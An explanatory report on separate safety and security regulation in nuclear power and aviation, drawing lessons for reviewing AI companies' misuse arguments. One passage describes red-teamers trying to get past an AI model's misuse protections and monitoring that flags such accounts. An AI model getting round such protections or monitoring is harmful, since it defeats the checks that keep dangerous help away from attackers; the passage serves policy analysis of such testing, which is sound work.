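# Separate safety and security regulators in nuclear power and aviation, and what they suggest for reviewing AI misuse risk

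## What safety, security and safeguards mean, and who regulates each

Safety is protection against unintended harm, as when a part fails, a river floods or someone turns the wrong valve. Security is protection against people who intend harm, such as saboteurs, thieves and hijackers. Operators in nuclear power and civil aviation have to provide both, and in each industry the two developed under separate rules, with different specialists and different secrecy practices. In some countries, separate agencies oversee them.

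Companies that build AI models now have to argue that people will not be able to use a model to cause serious harm, and governments have not settled who should check that argument. The nuclear power and aviation industries have decades of experience with the same question.

### Three kinds of protection at one reactor

The standard definitions of nuclear safety and nuclear security come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes international nuclear standards and inspects nuclear material. Both appear in *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24, 2010), a report by the IAEA's safety advisory group. Nuclear safety means proper operating conditions and the "prevention of accidents or mitigation of accident consequences", to protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation hazards. Nuclear security means the "prevention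 and detection of, and response to" malicious acts involving radioactive material or the sites that hold it, including theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and illegal transfer.

Safety and security deal with different causes of harm. Safety engineers plan for earthquakes, broken hardware, fires, loss of power and staff who apply a procedure wrongly. Security staff plan for people who deliberately try to get round the defences. At a power plant, both groups are trying to prevent a large release of radioactive material, and the IAEA presumes that the acceptable risk is the same whichever way the release begins. Some structures serve both purposes. The containment building, for example, holds radioactivity in after an accident and shields the reactor from attackers.

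Nuclear safeguards are checks that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. They differ from both safety and security. If a reactor's cooling pipe bursts because a weld has aged, that is a safety problem, and the designers should have provided enough spare equipment for cooling to continue when one set fails. If a contractor with a grudge cuts the same pipe, the core heats up in the same way, but the problem is one of security. The spare equipment still helps, since the saboteur has to reach more than one target, but a saboteur can choose what to disable, and much of the protection comes from vetting, locks, guards and police. Safeguards address a third case, in which the plant runs normally but the government that controls it secretly removes spent fuel to extract plutonium for a bomb.

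In safety and security the state supervises the operator, but under nuclear safeguards the state itself is inspected, so the inspectors have to come from outside. The IAEA counted 187 countries with safeguards agreements in force in 2022, and those agreements give it a legal right to inspect. Its safety and security missions are voluntary and happen only at a country's request, according to the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by its advisers in both fields. INSAG-24 leaves safeguards aside because they rarely conflict with safety at power plants, and they play little part in what follows for the same reason.

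The IAEA warns in its newer glossary of nuclear terms that there is "not an exact distinction" between safety and security. The glossary ties security to intentional acts but describes safety as concerned with harm from radiation "whatever the cause", which would make a successful sabotage a safety matter too. Below, "safety" refers only to unintended harm, because this narrower sense is more useful for comparing regulators.

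### Three meanings of "safeguards"

"Safeguards" is the most confusing of the three words because American nuclear regulators and AI developers each give it their own meaning. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, uses the word in its glossary entry *Safeguards* to cover both accounting for weapons-usable and similar material and the guards and security equipment around it.

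That domestic sense explains the name of Safeguards Information (SGI), which consists of unclassified details about the physical protection of reactors, spent fuel shipments and other radioactive material. SGI concerns security, not IAEA inspections. Its handling resembles that of Confidential material, the lowest grade of classified information, according to NRC's *Information Security*. A broader American category, sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information (SUNSI), includes personal records, legal advice, trade secrets and some details of plant security that do not qualify as SGI.

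AI developers use "safeguards" to mean the measures that stop people from using a model harmfully. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor use and check who holds an account.

The word "misuse" can also confuse readers because its meaning differs between nuclear safeguards and AI. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) uses "diversion" for a state's removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities to make weapons. It reserves "misuse" for cases such as putting undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor and removing it once some has become plutonium. In AI, "misuse" means people using a model to do harm.

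The IAEA's advisers found that differing terms can make it harder for safety and security staff to work together, and recommended one common glossary. The rest of this report uses the terms as defined in the table.

| Expression in use elsewhere | What it refers to | Wording below |
|---|---|---|
| "Safeguards" at the IAEA | Checks that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons | Nuclear safeguards |
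| "Safeguards information" in US nuclear rules | Unclassified details of nuclear security measures | Safeguards Information (SGI) |
| "Safeguards" at AI companies | Refusals, filters, monitoring, account checks | Misuse protections |
| "Misuse" in nuclear safeguards | A state's undeclared use of inspected material or equipment | Not used; "misuse" is kept for AI |

### How aviation divides the work

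In aviation, different agencies often handle safety and security. Safety regulators approve aircraft designs and set the rules under which airlines fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) shares the work with national authorities in the European Union. Security bodies are responsible for screening passengers and bags and responding to threats. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has this role in the United States, and national authorities have it in the European Union, working under common EU rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, covers the two subjects in separate annexes to its founding treaty, with the airworthiness of aircraft in Annex 8 and security in Annex 17.

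In the United States, the FAA oversaw both aviation safety and security until early 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Security Technologies and Procedures* described the system in the autumn of 2001. Airlines were responsible for screening their passengers and generally hired contractors to do it, while the FAA regulated the screening, placed equipment in airports and carried out research.

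Its faults were known before the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Aviation Security*, testimony given later that month by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes an undercover test in 2000. GAO agents used fake police badges to enter secure areas at two airports, and could have carried weapons or explosives onto aircraft. Tests of the screeners had also found major shortcomings. The FAA was more than two years behind its own schedule for a rule on certifying screening companies.

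Congress responded within ten weeks with the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001), which became law on 19 November and gave a new agency, the TSA, three months to take over civil aviation security. The Act made part of the transfer by replacing the FAA's "Administrator" with the new agency's head almost everywhere in the chapter of federal law on aviation security. Staff, property and records also moved to the TSA, and the FAA's existing rules stayed in force until someone changed them, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2002).

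The public failure had been in screening, and the most visible change was in who did it. Congress also moved the writing and enforcing of security rules from the FAA to the TSA. The TSA therefore both runs the screening and regulates security, whereas the FAA had supervised screening that others carried out.

Congress foresaw that the two agencies might disagree. It told the TSA to work with the FAA on anything that could affect aviation safety or airline operations, and to give great weight to the views of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. If the FAA's head gave notice that a security action could make an aircraft less airworthy, the TSA could not go ahead unless the Secretary of Transportation approved. Congress also let the TSA issue urgent security directives without notice or public comment, subject to later review by an oversight board. Both agencies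 reported to the Secretary of Transportation until the TSA moved to the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003.

### Safety cases and misuse arguments

A regulator is a public body with legal power over an activity. It sets requirements, grants or refuses licences, inspects, and acts against those who break the rules. The IAEA says that a nuclear regulator should also be independent of the operators and of any part of government that promotes the industry. Some countries have one regulator for both nuclear safety and nuclear security, while others have a separate regulator for each.

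A regulator can check an operator against fixed rules or ask it for a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe. For nuclear sites, the IAEA defines a safety case as "a collection of arguments and evidence" that a facility or activity is safe, normally including a statement of how much confidence the findings deserve. A waste repository's safety case should also identify unresolved issues. In other fields too, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting matters because an argument that holds for a reactor on a quiet coast may fail for the same design on a coast exposed to tsunamis.

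Suppose an AI company wants to sell access to a model with an expert's knowledge of microbiology. Part of its safety case will cover accidents, such as the model giving a hospital the wrong dose of a drug. In another part, called the misuse argument, the company has to argue that people trying to cause harm with the model, such as a customer who wants to make a pathogen, will not get dangerous help from it.

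The argument might start with testers switching off the misuse protections and finding that the model could teach a would-be attacker a lot. The company then turns the protections back on and pays skilled outsiders to get past them, which they occasionally do after days of trying. The company's monitoring team shows that it usually notices such attempts within hours and closes the account. The company concludes that hardly anyone could get enough help to matter before losing access.

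To test that reasoning, a reviewer would need to see which attacks worked and how the monitoring team picks out suspicious accounts, which are details an attacker would also want. Nuclear regulators know this difficulty. The IAEA's advisers pointed out that information in a nuclear safety case can also be useful to someone with malicious intent.

The misuse argument therefore appears in a document with "safety" in its name, but it concerns what the nuclear industry would call security. The label matters because the two fields handle information in opposite ways. Nuclear safety staff share what they learn as widely as they can, so that a mishap at one plant does not happen again at another, while security staff keep information within a small group. An AI company that shares as widely may give attackers instructions they can use, but if it restricts information as tightly, outside experts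 may have nothing to check. The history of nuclear power and aviation bears on who should judge an argument about attackers and who may see the evidence.

### Four kinds of interface problem

Nuclear specialists call the meeting point of safety and security the interface. The IAEA's advisers apply the word to any feature of a site, organisation or set of rules through which the two affect each other. Such a feature can benefit both, as the containment building does. An interface problem is a harm or risk that arises because people make safety and security decisions separately. These problems fall into four kinds, and a single case can belong to more than one.

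- A conflict: a measure that serves one purpose damages the other. Barriers that slow down intruders at a nuclear plant can also keep out the fire brigade or block the staff's escape route.
- A gap: a danger lies between two reviews and nobody examines it. One reviewer checks a plant's digital controls for faults, another checks the gates and guards, and neither asks whether a hacker could trigger one of the faults from outside.
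- Duplicated work: two bodies do much the same job twice. The IAEA itself prepares safety standards and security guidance through separate processes and committees, and its advisers judged in 2023 that a common process would probably work better and use fewer resources.
- Blocked information: secrecy on one side keeps the other from learning what it needs. A mishap at one plant exposes a weakness that an attacker could use, the operator restricts the report, and engineers at a similar plant never hear what went wrong.

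## How reviewing for attackers differs from reviewing for accidents

Safety reviewers at a nuclear plant ask how often equipment will fail and whether the plant can cope when it does. Security reviewers assume that attackers of a given strength have arrived and ask whether the defences would stop them. The methods differ because attack rates are harder to estimate than failure rates. Pumps and valves fail often and regularly enough for engineers to calculate a rate, but attacks on nuclear plants are rare, and attackers change their plans when they learn how a plant defends itself.

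### How engineers estimate the risk of an accident

Part of a safety review covers design basis accidents, which designers must ensure a plant can withstand. A typical example is the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. The operator must show that the core would stay cool even if one set of safety equipment failed at the same time, a test the IAEA's advisers call the single failure criterion. Engineers choose these accidents largely by expert judgement and past experience, so they do not need an exact frequency for each.

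They often add a probabilistic assessment, which combines failure rates to estimate how often a serious accident will happen. In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor rules to make more use of risk estimates, as gHale reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

Suppose that a plant loses its outside power once in ten years and then needs at least one of two emergency pumps to cool the core. Each pump fails once in every 100 demands, meaning times when the plant calls on it. If the failures are independent, so that a fault in one pump makes a fault in the other no more likely, engineers can multiply:

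1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. If the plant needs them once every ten years, it loses all cooling from them about once in 100,000 years.

Accidental failures are not always independent either. A flood might reach both pumps, or a mechanic might make the same mistake on each. If 5 in every 100 pump failures have a shared cause, both pumps fail together at least once in 2,000 demands, five times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates would give. Engineers can still estimate the share of failures with a common cause from records, because floods and careless repairs do not adapt to the plant's defences.

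### What an attacker does to the calculation

The chance of losing both pumps equals the chance of losing one multiplied by the chance of losing the other *given that the first has failed*. If a saboteur can reach both pumps, the latter is close to 1, so the multiplication that produced 1 in 10,000 is no longer valid, and buying more reliable pumps would not fix that. *Purpose and scope*, in the US government's online collection of regulations (eCFR), requires American operators to plan for attackers who know which equipment to hit, have inside help and may come through several entry points at once.

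Part of the calculation survives. The figure of once in 100,000 years still describes ordinary failures, and the risk from attacks comes on top of it. That extra risk depends on three things:

- how often attackers try
- how likely they are to reach both pumps when they do
- how much radioactive material would then escape

Nobody has a good figure for how often attackers will try. Security staff can stage mock attacks to test whether attackers would reach the pumps, and engineers can study a release with much the same models they use for accidents.

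Many safety features also keep some of their value against attackers. If the saboteur reaches only one pump, the other still works 99 times in 100. Spare equipment therefore helps most when designers put it in separate places behind separate locks. The containment building still works if the attackers have not breached it. The IAEA's advisers add that passive systems, which designers use to avoid human error, may be harder to tamper with.

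### Who decides how strong the attacker is

Reviewers cannot say how often attackers will come, so they decide how strong an attack an operator must be able to defend against. This is called the design basis threat, and it specifies the attackers' numbers, weapons and skills. The NRC has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979.

The state writes the design basis threat because it has intelligence about possible attackers that operators lack. In the United States, the NRC writes it with advice from intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that revised the rule after the attacks of 11 September 2001, explains how officials chose the number of attackers. They compared the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including a few unusually large ones. They also studied terrorists' training manuals and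 the small number of attacks on protected sites.

The counting still required judgement. Members of the public argued that plants should be ready for about 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September. The NRC replied that one official report described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation counted a single act by four teams. The same event is evidence for one group of 19 or for groups of about five, depending on how it is counted.

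The number that the NRC settled on is secret, because if attackers learned that a plant had to be ready for six people, they could send seven. The public rule mentions automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber attack. The exact weapons and other specifics are in documents that are classified or SGI, which only people with clearance and a need to know may read.

This secrecy makes the threat hard for outsiders to challenge. Some commenters objected that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, had seen draft documents that the public had not. The NRC answered that the institute had clearance and needed the details to help plants plan their defences, and that anyone could suggest a suitable number of attackers without seeing the documents. But the public could not tell whether a suggested number was higher or lower than the one in force.

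### Attacks beyond the design basis threat

When setting the design basis threat, NRC staff consider tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. They do not use the worst attack imaginable, because the NRC reasoned that there is no limit to the attacks people can invent. The NRC sets the upper limit at what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defeat. Guards at American plants cannot legally carry the most powerful military weapons, for example. The NRC also left stopping a hijacked airliner to the armed forces and the aviation agencies, but it ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage from a crash.

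Above that limit, the operator and the state share responsibility, and the boundary between their duties is vague. The IAEA's advisers say that the state must be ready to reinforce the guards and, if necessary, retake the plant. Commenters asked the NRC to mark where the operator's duty ends and the government's begins, but it declined, calling a fixed boundary neither possible nor desirable. The NRC expects guards to keep fighting a stronger force, though less effectively. Even below the limit, the federal rules republished by CustomsMobile in May 2026 include an arrangement in which the plant delays the attackers and police or other outside forces defeat them.

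An older American rule, 10 CFR 50.13, also limits what operators must do. Under NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), a company applying for a reactor licence need not add features specifically to protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The rule dates from a time when officials feared that Cuba might attack plants in Florida. It was still in force in July 2026, according to the contents list in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*.

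The words "or other person" in the 1967 rule could cover a terrorist group, and commenters asked why al-Qaeda would not count as an enemy. The NRC replied that the rule was mainly about attacks that normally only a foreign military could carry out. The design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not who they are. On that reading, a plant must be ready for a small team even if a foreign government sent it.

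The division can leave a gap between reviews. The NRC can check an operator's plan against the design basis threat, but it cannot order troops to a plant to defend against a stronger threat.

### Does a risk have to be measurable to be reviewed?

Some regulators and lawyers have gone further and argued that attacks do not belong in ordinary review at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. An ordinary review weighs risks by how likely they are.
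2. Nobody can estimate how likely an attack on a particular plant is.
3. Without that estimate, a study of attacks would be guesswork.
4. Reviewers should therefore leave attacks out of the ordinary review and deal with them elsewhere.

The claim that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack is largely right, because there are few past attacks to count and attackers choose their targets partly by how well defended they are. But a study need not be guesswork, since reviewers in the pump example lacked only the frequency of attacks and could still examine the defences and the possible release. The design basis threat is also a way to study attacks without knowing how often they will happen. Reviews for accidents do not always depend on likelihood either, as engineers choose design basis accidents partly by judgement.

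Without an estimate of how often attacks will happen, a reviewer cannot say whether a plant would prevent more harm by spending a million dollars on guards or on flood walls. That makes it harder to set priorities, but it is not a reason to ignore attacks.

### The Mothers for Peace ruling

A federal appeals court considered the argument in a dispute over spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In December 2001 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, applied for a licence to build a store for up to 140 casks of the fuel. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of projects they approve. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, joined the Sierra Club and a private citizen in asking the NRC to include the effects of a terrorist attack in its study.

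The NRC refused for four reasons. It considered an attack too remote from the licensing decision. It held that nobody could determine the risk, so a study would probably be meaningless. It pointed out that the law did not require a "worst-case" analysis, and it thought a public process was unsuitable for sensitive security matters.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected all four (Thomas, 2006). Judge Thomas wrote that reviewers can assess likely methods of attack, a plant's weak points and the possible releases without a numerical probability. The NRC had similarly proposed in 1983 to use scenarios and expert judgement for causes of accidents on which data were scarce, including sabotage and earthquakes. The judges also found it hard to see how attacks could be "remote and speculative"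 when the NRC was carrying out a "top to bottom" review of security against them.

Thomas also noted that the groups had asked for the range of likely effects if an attack happened, not the most extreme case. The Supreme Court had already required the Navy to do an environmental review whose results it could not publish. Secrecy might therefore change how the NRC did its study, but it did not excuse the NRC from doing one. The public could still supply information without seeing the results.

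The judges held only that the NRC's reasons did not justify a blanket refusal to consider attacks, and they left the agency free to decide how to consider them. They did not find that an attack was likely or that the store was unsafe, and they upheld the NRC's refusal to hold a hearing on security across the whole site.

The judges made a good case that reviewers can study an attack without knowing its likelihood. Their suggestion that the NRC could estimate the likelihood was weaker. They cited the national terrorism alert system, which gives no odds for a single plant, and the NRC's security review, which was mainly about defences. Thomas relied on a 1989 dissent for the point that no law lets the NRC ignore a risk because it is unquantifiable. Lighty, a lawyer at the NRC, recounts in *Circuit-Splitting the Atom* (2014) that the majority in that case had let the NRC leave out sabotage because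 a study would not be meaningful.

### How the NRC confined the ruling

A federal appeals court's ruling binds agencies only in that court's region. In February 2007 the NRC announced that it disagreed with the Ninth Circuit's decision in the Diablo Canyon case. It would obey the decision but would not study attacks in environmental reviews outside that circuit. By Lighty's count, only 8 of 114 major NRC-licensed facilities were in the Ninth Circuit. NRC commissioner Gregory Jaczko dissented and called the policy "unnecessary and risky".

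The Third Circuit, which includes New Jersey, upheld the NRC's position in 2009 in a case about the Oyster Creek reactor. It reasoned that an attack would require both a criminal and a failure by every agency responsible for stopping one, so the licence was not a close enough cause. This argument concerns legal responsibility, so it would apply even if someone could calculate the risk exactly. The two courts still disagreed when Lighty wrote in 2014, and the Supreme Court had not settled the matter. An agency therefore had to consider terrorism when it licensed a fuel store in California, but not when it licensed the same design in New Jersey.

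The NRC also argued that an environmental study would repeat work it already did in its security reviews. That is a better reason than the difficulty of measuring the risk, but it holds only if the security review covers the same questions. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit allowed the NRC to withhold its whole analysis of attacks on the Diablo Canyon store.

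The Department of Energy lost a similar case in the Ninth Circuit in October 2006 but responded differently. Within weeks it told its staff to consider sabotage and terrorism in environmental reviews across the country, for both nuclear and non-nuclear projects. It had already done this voluntarily for years, which suggests that such studies are practical.

### Should the acceptable risk be the same?

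The IAEA's advisers presume that the acceptable risk of a release is the same whether an accident or an attack causes it. This is reasonable because people living near the plant receive the same dose either way. The presumption also helps settle disputes. When safety and security measures conflict and no solution satisfies both, the advisers recommend the option with the lowest overall risk to the public.

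It is much harder to show that a plant meets the standard. Suppose a country accepts one large release from attacks per million years at each plant, and mock attackers succeed in one exercise out of 20. If every real success would cause a large release, attacks as strong as the mock ones must happen no more than once in 50,000 years at each plant. For a country with 100 plants, that means at most one attack every 500 years across all of them. Regulators could not confirm such a low rate from a few decades without an attack, and a new terrorist group or a war could change it suddenly.

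American practice also gives reason to doubt the presumption. The NRC limits the design basis threat to what private guards can reasonably handle, and that limit need not match any level of risk to the public. The NRC maintains that it did not consider cost when it set the limit, and that plants are adequately protected because government forces help defend them. Even so, the risk from attacks would match the risk from accidents only if those forces dealt with enough of the attacks that the guards could not stop.

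## When security measures obstruct safety at nuclear plants

Many security measures at a nuclear plant, such as locked doors, fences and guarded corridors, work by delaying attackers, but they can also delay firefighters and reactor operators. American plants deal with this mainly by checking each proposed change for harm to safety or security before making it.

### Barriers, closed areas and fields of fire

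The barriers that delay attackers until outside forces arrive also obstruct fire crews and escaping staff. The IAEA's safety advisers point out that attackers can also use routes that help crews and staff move faster. An exit that opens freely from the inside lets a worker escape from smoke, but an accomplice on the staff can also open it for someone waiting outside.

During an attack, guards may close parts of the plant that operators may need to enter, for example to open a valve by hand after the attackers have damaged its controls. Keeping the operators out may turn the attack into a reactor accident, but if the guards let people through, they risk admitting an attacker or putting staff in the line of fire.

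A field of fire is the area guards can shoot into from a protected position. The IAEA's advisers warn that it may contain safety equipment or the route to it. NRC's *Managing the Safety/Security Interface* (2015), a guide for plant operators, describes plant fires in which a worker has to walk to equipment and operate it by hand. The plant's safety analysis assumes the worker will arrive in time. If the route crosses a field of fire, the worker may arrive late or not at all, which would invalidate the analysis.

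Safety and security can conflict even when no one is attacking the plant. Heavy concrete around equipment can keep technicians from reaching it for routine maintenance. The NRC asks plants to consider whether passwords on the devices used to shut down a reactor could delay operators in an emergency. Safety work can also weaken security. Electricians who cut power to an area for maintenance may switch off its cameras, and scaffolding or a parked trailer can block the guards' view.

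### Measures that serve both purposes

Like the containment building and backup safety equipment, access control protects against both accidents and attacks. It keeps untrained workers away from radiation and from equipment they might damage. It also keeps intruders out of radioactive areas, since radiation alone might not deter someone willing to die. In an evacuation, entry records show whether everyone has left.

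A locked door can therefore help or harm safety, depending on details such as who carries a key and whether the lock works without electricity. So engineers have to assess each door individually, in its location.

Plants also need both safety and security specialists to identify and protect their vital areas, which contain equipment that a saboteur could use to cause a dangerous release. According to the IAEA's 2023 advisory report, only nuclear safety experts can in practice identify that equipment in a complex plant. Security specialists then work out how to defend it against the design basis threat.

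### Few published cases

The IAEA's advisers and the NRC describe these conflicts as possibilities, and neither names a plant where a barrier delayed a fire crew or trapped a worker.

A Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) task force of safety and security experts looked for real events in national experience and international incident reports, including events rated 2 or higher on the seven-level international scale. Its report, *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), lists 13 areas where safety and security meet but describes no individual event. One of its recommendations, that plants need a thorough process for reviewing modifications, has a footnote that cites German operating experience but gives no details of what happened.

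Secrecy probably explains part of the lack of published cases. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to strengthen their security, and it finished approving their revised plans in October 2004. *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (Federal Register, 2009) says that the measures included more patrols, but that the details are Safeguards Information (SGI), which is withheld from the public. A public account of a fire crew stuck at one of the new barriers might have to describe the barrier. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that conflicts are rare, though it isn't evidence that they are common either.

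### The American rule on changes to a plant

The NRC regulates both safety and security, but these conflicts still arise because different departments within a plant plan its fire routes and its guard posts. The NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 73.58) therefore requires operators to assess and manage possible harm to safety and security, including harm to the emergency plan, before they change a plant's configuration, condition or security.

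The rule covers many kinds of changes. FindLaw's copy lists physical modifications, new procedures, maintenance, access restrictions, changes to what operators or guards do, and changes to the security plan. The rule applies to both planned work and "emergent" work, which comes up at short notice, such as an urgent repair.

The rule does not specify whom an operator must consult. The NRC's guide, first issued in June 2009, provides that detail, although plants may comply in other ways. It calls for people who know each field to help plan work and for a way to get each proposal to the right reviewers. It lists 13 fields, including operations, fire protection, emergency planning and security. Plants can use existing committees. The guide also offers 16 sample questions for screening a change, and a yes to any of them means the plant may need to take further steps.

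Under separate NRC guidance on plant changes, operators can skip the usual evaluation for maintenance and for some temporary modifications expected to last less than 90 days, but they must still deal with any harm to security before the work starts.

When reviewers find a possible conflict, the operator must tell the appropriate staff and take "compensatory and/or mitigative actions" that keep the plant within both its safety and its security requirements. If maintenance switches off a camera, for example, the operator might post a guard there. The rule gives neither safety nor security priority. It also lets the operator choose the solution and does not separately require the NRC's approval. Under another rule, the plant must audit, at least every 24 months, how well it manages these conflicts.

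### A locked barrier on the way to a pump room

The plant in the earlier example needs at least one of its two emergency pumps whenever it loses outside power. Suppose its security department decides that attackers could reach one of the pump rooms too quickly and proposes a steel door with an electronic card lock in the corridor outside.

If the pump does not start automatically, an operator has 10 minutes to start it by hand. The walk takes 5 minutes and the start takes 3, which leaves 2 to spare. The proposal would go through the procedure as follows:

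1. **Trigger.** The door is a physical modification and a restriction on access, so the plant must check it before anyone installs it.
2. **Consultation.** The security department sends the plan to operations, fire protection, maintenance and emergency planning. Firefighters need to know whether they can get hoses through, and maintenance staff whether a replacement motor will fit.
3. **Assessment.** Operators find that a card opens the door in 10 seconds. But the plant needs the pump after losing outside power, and the same power cut could disable the lock. Fetching a key from the control room would add 4 minutes, so the pump would start after 12 minutes, 2 minutes too late.
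4. **Response.** The security department and the operators now have to find a solution that works for both. A lock that opens when the power fails would let the operators through, but attackers could open it by cutting the power. WENRA suggests a mechanical backup for electric doors. If operators carry keys and need 30 seconds to unlock the door, the pump starts after eight and a half minutes.
5. **Follow-up.** The plant changes its procedures, trains the operators and keeps track of the keys. Auditors can later check that the operators on shift really carry them.

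Guards may also plan to fire along the corridor during an attack, in which case an operator with a key still could not reach the pump safely. The plant could move the guard post or arrange a protected route. It could also stop relying on operators to start this pump manually during an attack, but it would then depend more on the other pump and might have to defend that one better.

The procedure works here because someone asks what happens to the lock in a power cut. If the reviewers had tested the door only under normal conditions, they would have measured a 10-second delay and approved the lock.

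### Safety culture and security culture

The IAEA's safety advisers introduced the idea of safety culture after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. In a safety culture, an organisation and its staff treat safety as an overriding priority and give it the attention it deserves. Security culture came later, with a similar definition. Both depend on staff who question what they see and report problems.

Safety and security cultures clash over information, which safety staff share widely and security staff restrict. Security staff want to hide weaknesses, and they worry that news of one malicious act will encourage others. Many of them also come from the military or the police, unlike most of their colleagues. Safety culture encourages engineers to ask why a door is locked, but a guard may find the question suspicious.

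Neither openness, the usual practice in safety, nor secrecy, the usual practice in security, works in every case. A probabilistic safety study may show which combination of failures would do the most damage, and a saboteur could use it to choose targets. The IAEA's advisers therefore want plants to protect such details. But the 2023 report concludes that security specialists share too little information, and that this weakens security because people understand the threats and defences less well.

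The 2023 advisers think that separate cultures were useful while security was becoming a priority, but that plants and governments should now move towards an integrated one. They recommend that safety and security experts train each other and that organisations publish more information that is not sensitive. WENRA's advice is more practical:

- Safety and security staff should work together at every stage of a modification, and preferably from the first design.
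- Plants should have an independent oversight process that can identify and resolve conflicts.
- Workers should be able to comment on measures that particularly affect them and suggest alternatives.
- Emergency teams should not assume that an event is an accident or an attack until they have confirmed the cause.

Joint training would make the security department in the pump example more likely to call the operators before ordering the door, but it would not settle what the department could tell them about the guards' plans. The secrecy also extends to security guidance. Several recommendations in WENRA's report, including the one about workers' comments, draw on a German security guideline from 1995 that is restricted.

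### What a check can miss

A check finds a conflict between safety and security only if somebody recognises it. The NRC's 16 sample questions cover many dangers, including delays to emergency and armed staff, blocked firefighting equipment and delays caused by passwords, but none directly addresses whether a permanent barrier would slow an operator on the way to a pump. The guide does list installing barriers among the activities to review, so a careful reviewer should think of this problem, but someone who only works through the questions might miss it.

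Small delays can also add up. Suppose the plant installs three doors on the same route over several years, and each adds 50 seconds. Each fits within the 2 minutes to spare, so three reviewers could each approve one. Together the doors add 2.5 minutes, and the operator arrives too late. To catch this, a reviewer has to time the whole route, not only the latest change.

Older barriers may go unreviewed because the rule applies when something changes. When the NRC issued its guide, the security measures ordered after 2001 had already been in place at plants for several years. Audits could still find a badly placed barrier, since plants that follow the guide look for existing conditions as well as new activities. But an auditor who reads only the records of recent changes would not see it.

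Plants also cannot review every decision that guards will make in an attack. The IAEA's advisers recommend identifying in advance the situations that leave no time for consultation, and writing procedures for them. In other situations, outside forces should consult the operator closely before acting on the site. Joint exercises can expose conflicts that written plans miss, such as the closure of a corridor that an operator needs. The exercises themselves also need review, because plants may put barriers around safety equipment to stop guards from bumping into it, and those barriers can get in an operator's way.

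Reviewers also need access to the information that would reveal a conflict. A fire engineer may have access to the drawing of the new door but not to the Safeguards Information (SGI) that shows where guards would shoot. The guards' planners may not know that the plant's safety analysis counts on an operator using the corridor, so each could honestly report no conflict. The NRC's guide says that the plant must get proposals to the appropriate staff, but it does not explain what to do when those staff are not allowed to see the security plan.

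A plant could clear a few safety engineers to read the plan. Or its security staff could tell the engineers the practical consequence without the reason, for instance that operators may be unable to use a corridor for 30 minutes during an attack. The engineers could then find the conflict, but they couldn't judge whether the guards could avoid it by standing somewhere else.

Even people with access to Safeguards Information (SGI) can find it awkward to use. American plants must keep it on computers with no network connection, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a significant burden, particularly for companies trying to build security into new reactor designs. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed letting authorised staff view SGI on protected networks. This would make SGI easier to use for people who already have access, but would not give access to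 anyone new.

### The proposal to replace the rule

The same proposal, published in June 2026, would replace 10 CFR 73.58 with a shorter requirement in the main security rule for power reactors. The NRC says the present rule contains details that belong in guidance. Operators would still have to evaluate and manage changes to prevent or reduce harm to safety or security. The proposal would also replace the fixed 24-month security review with reviews timed according to risk.

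In the *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, NRC staff recorded no known technical or regulatory issues with the existing guide and judged that it gave plants enough information to comply. This assessment covers only the document and does not show how many conflicts plants catch.

Some other proposed changes could also affect how safety and security staff work together. Plants could rely on the police or other outside forces for part of their armed response, or for all of it with the NRC's prior approval. Outside officers are likely to know less than a plant's own guards about which equipment keeps the reactor cool. The NRC would also cut the required tactical drills at power reactors from four a year to two, which would leave fewer chances to discover that a guard's position blocks an operator's route. However, the NRC expects more flexible rules to help designers of new reactors plan safety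 and security together, which could prevent some conflicts.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticized the whole proposal. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), it argued that the proposal was meant to save reactor owners money and would make plants more vulnerable to attack. The NRC estimates savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all for the industry, and says protection would remain adequate.

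The public comment period on the proposal closed on 27 July 2026. The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order that led to both.

Under the shorter requirement, a plant would still have to consider how a locked door affects its operators. But the explicit duty to tell the appropriate staff about a conflict would move from the rule into guidance that plants need not follow. If a security department found a problem with the door and never told the operators, an NRC inspector would have a less specific rule to enforce.

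## The 2017 ban on large electronics in aircraft cabins

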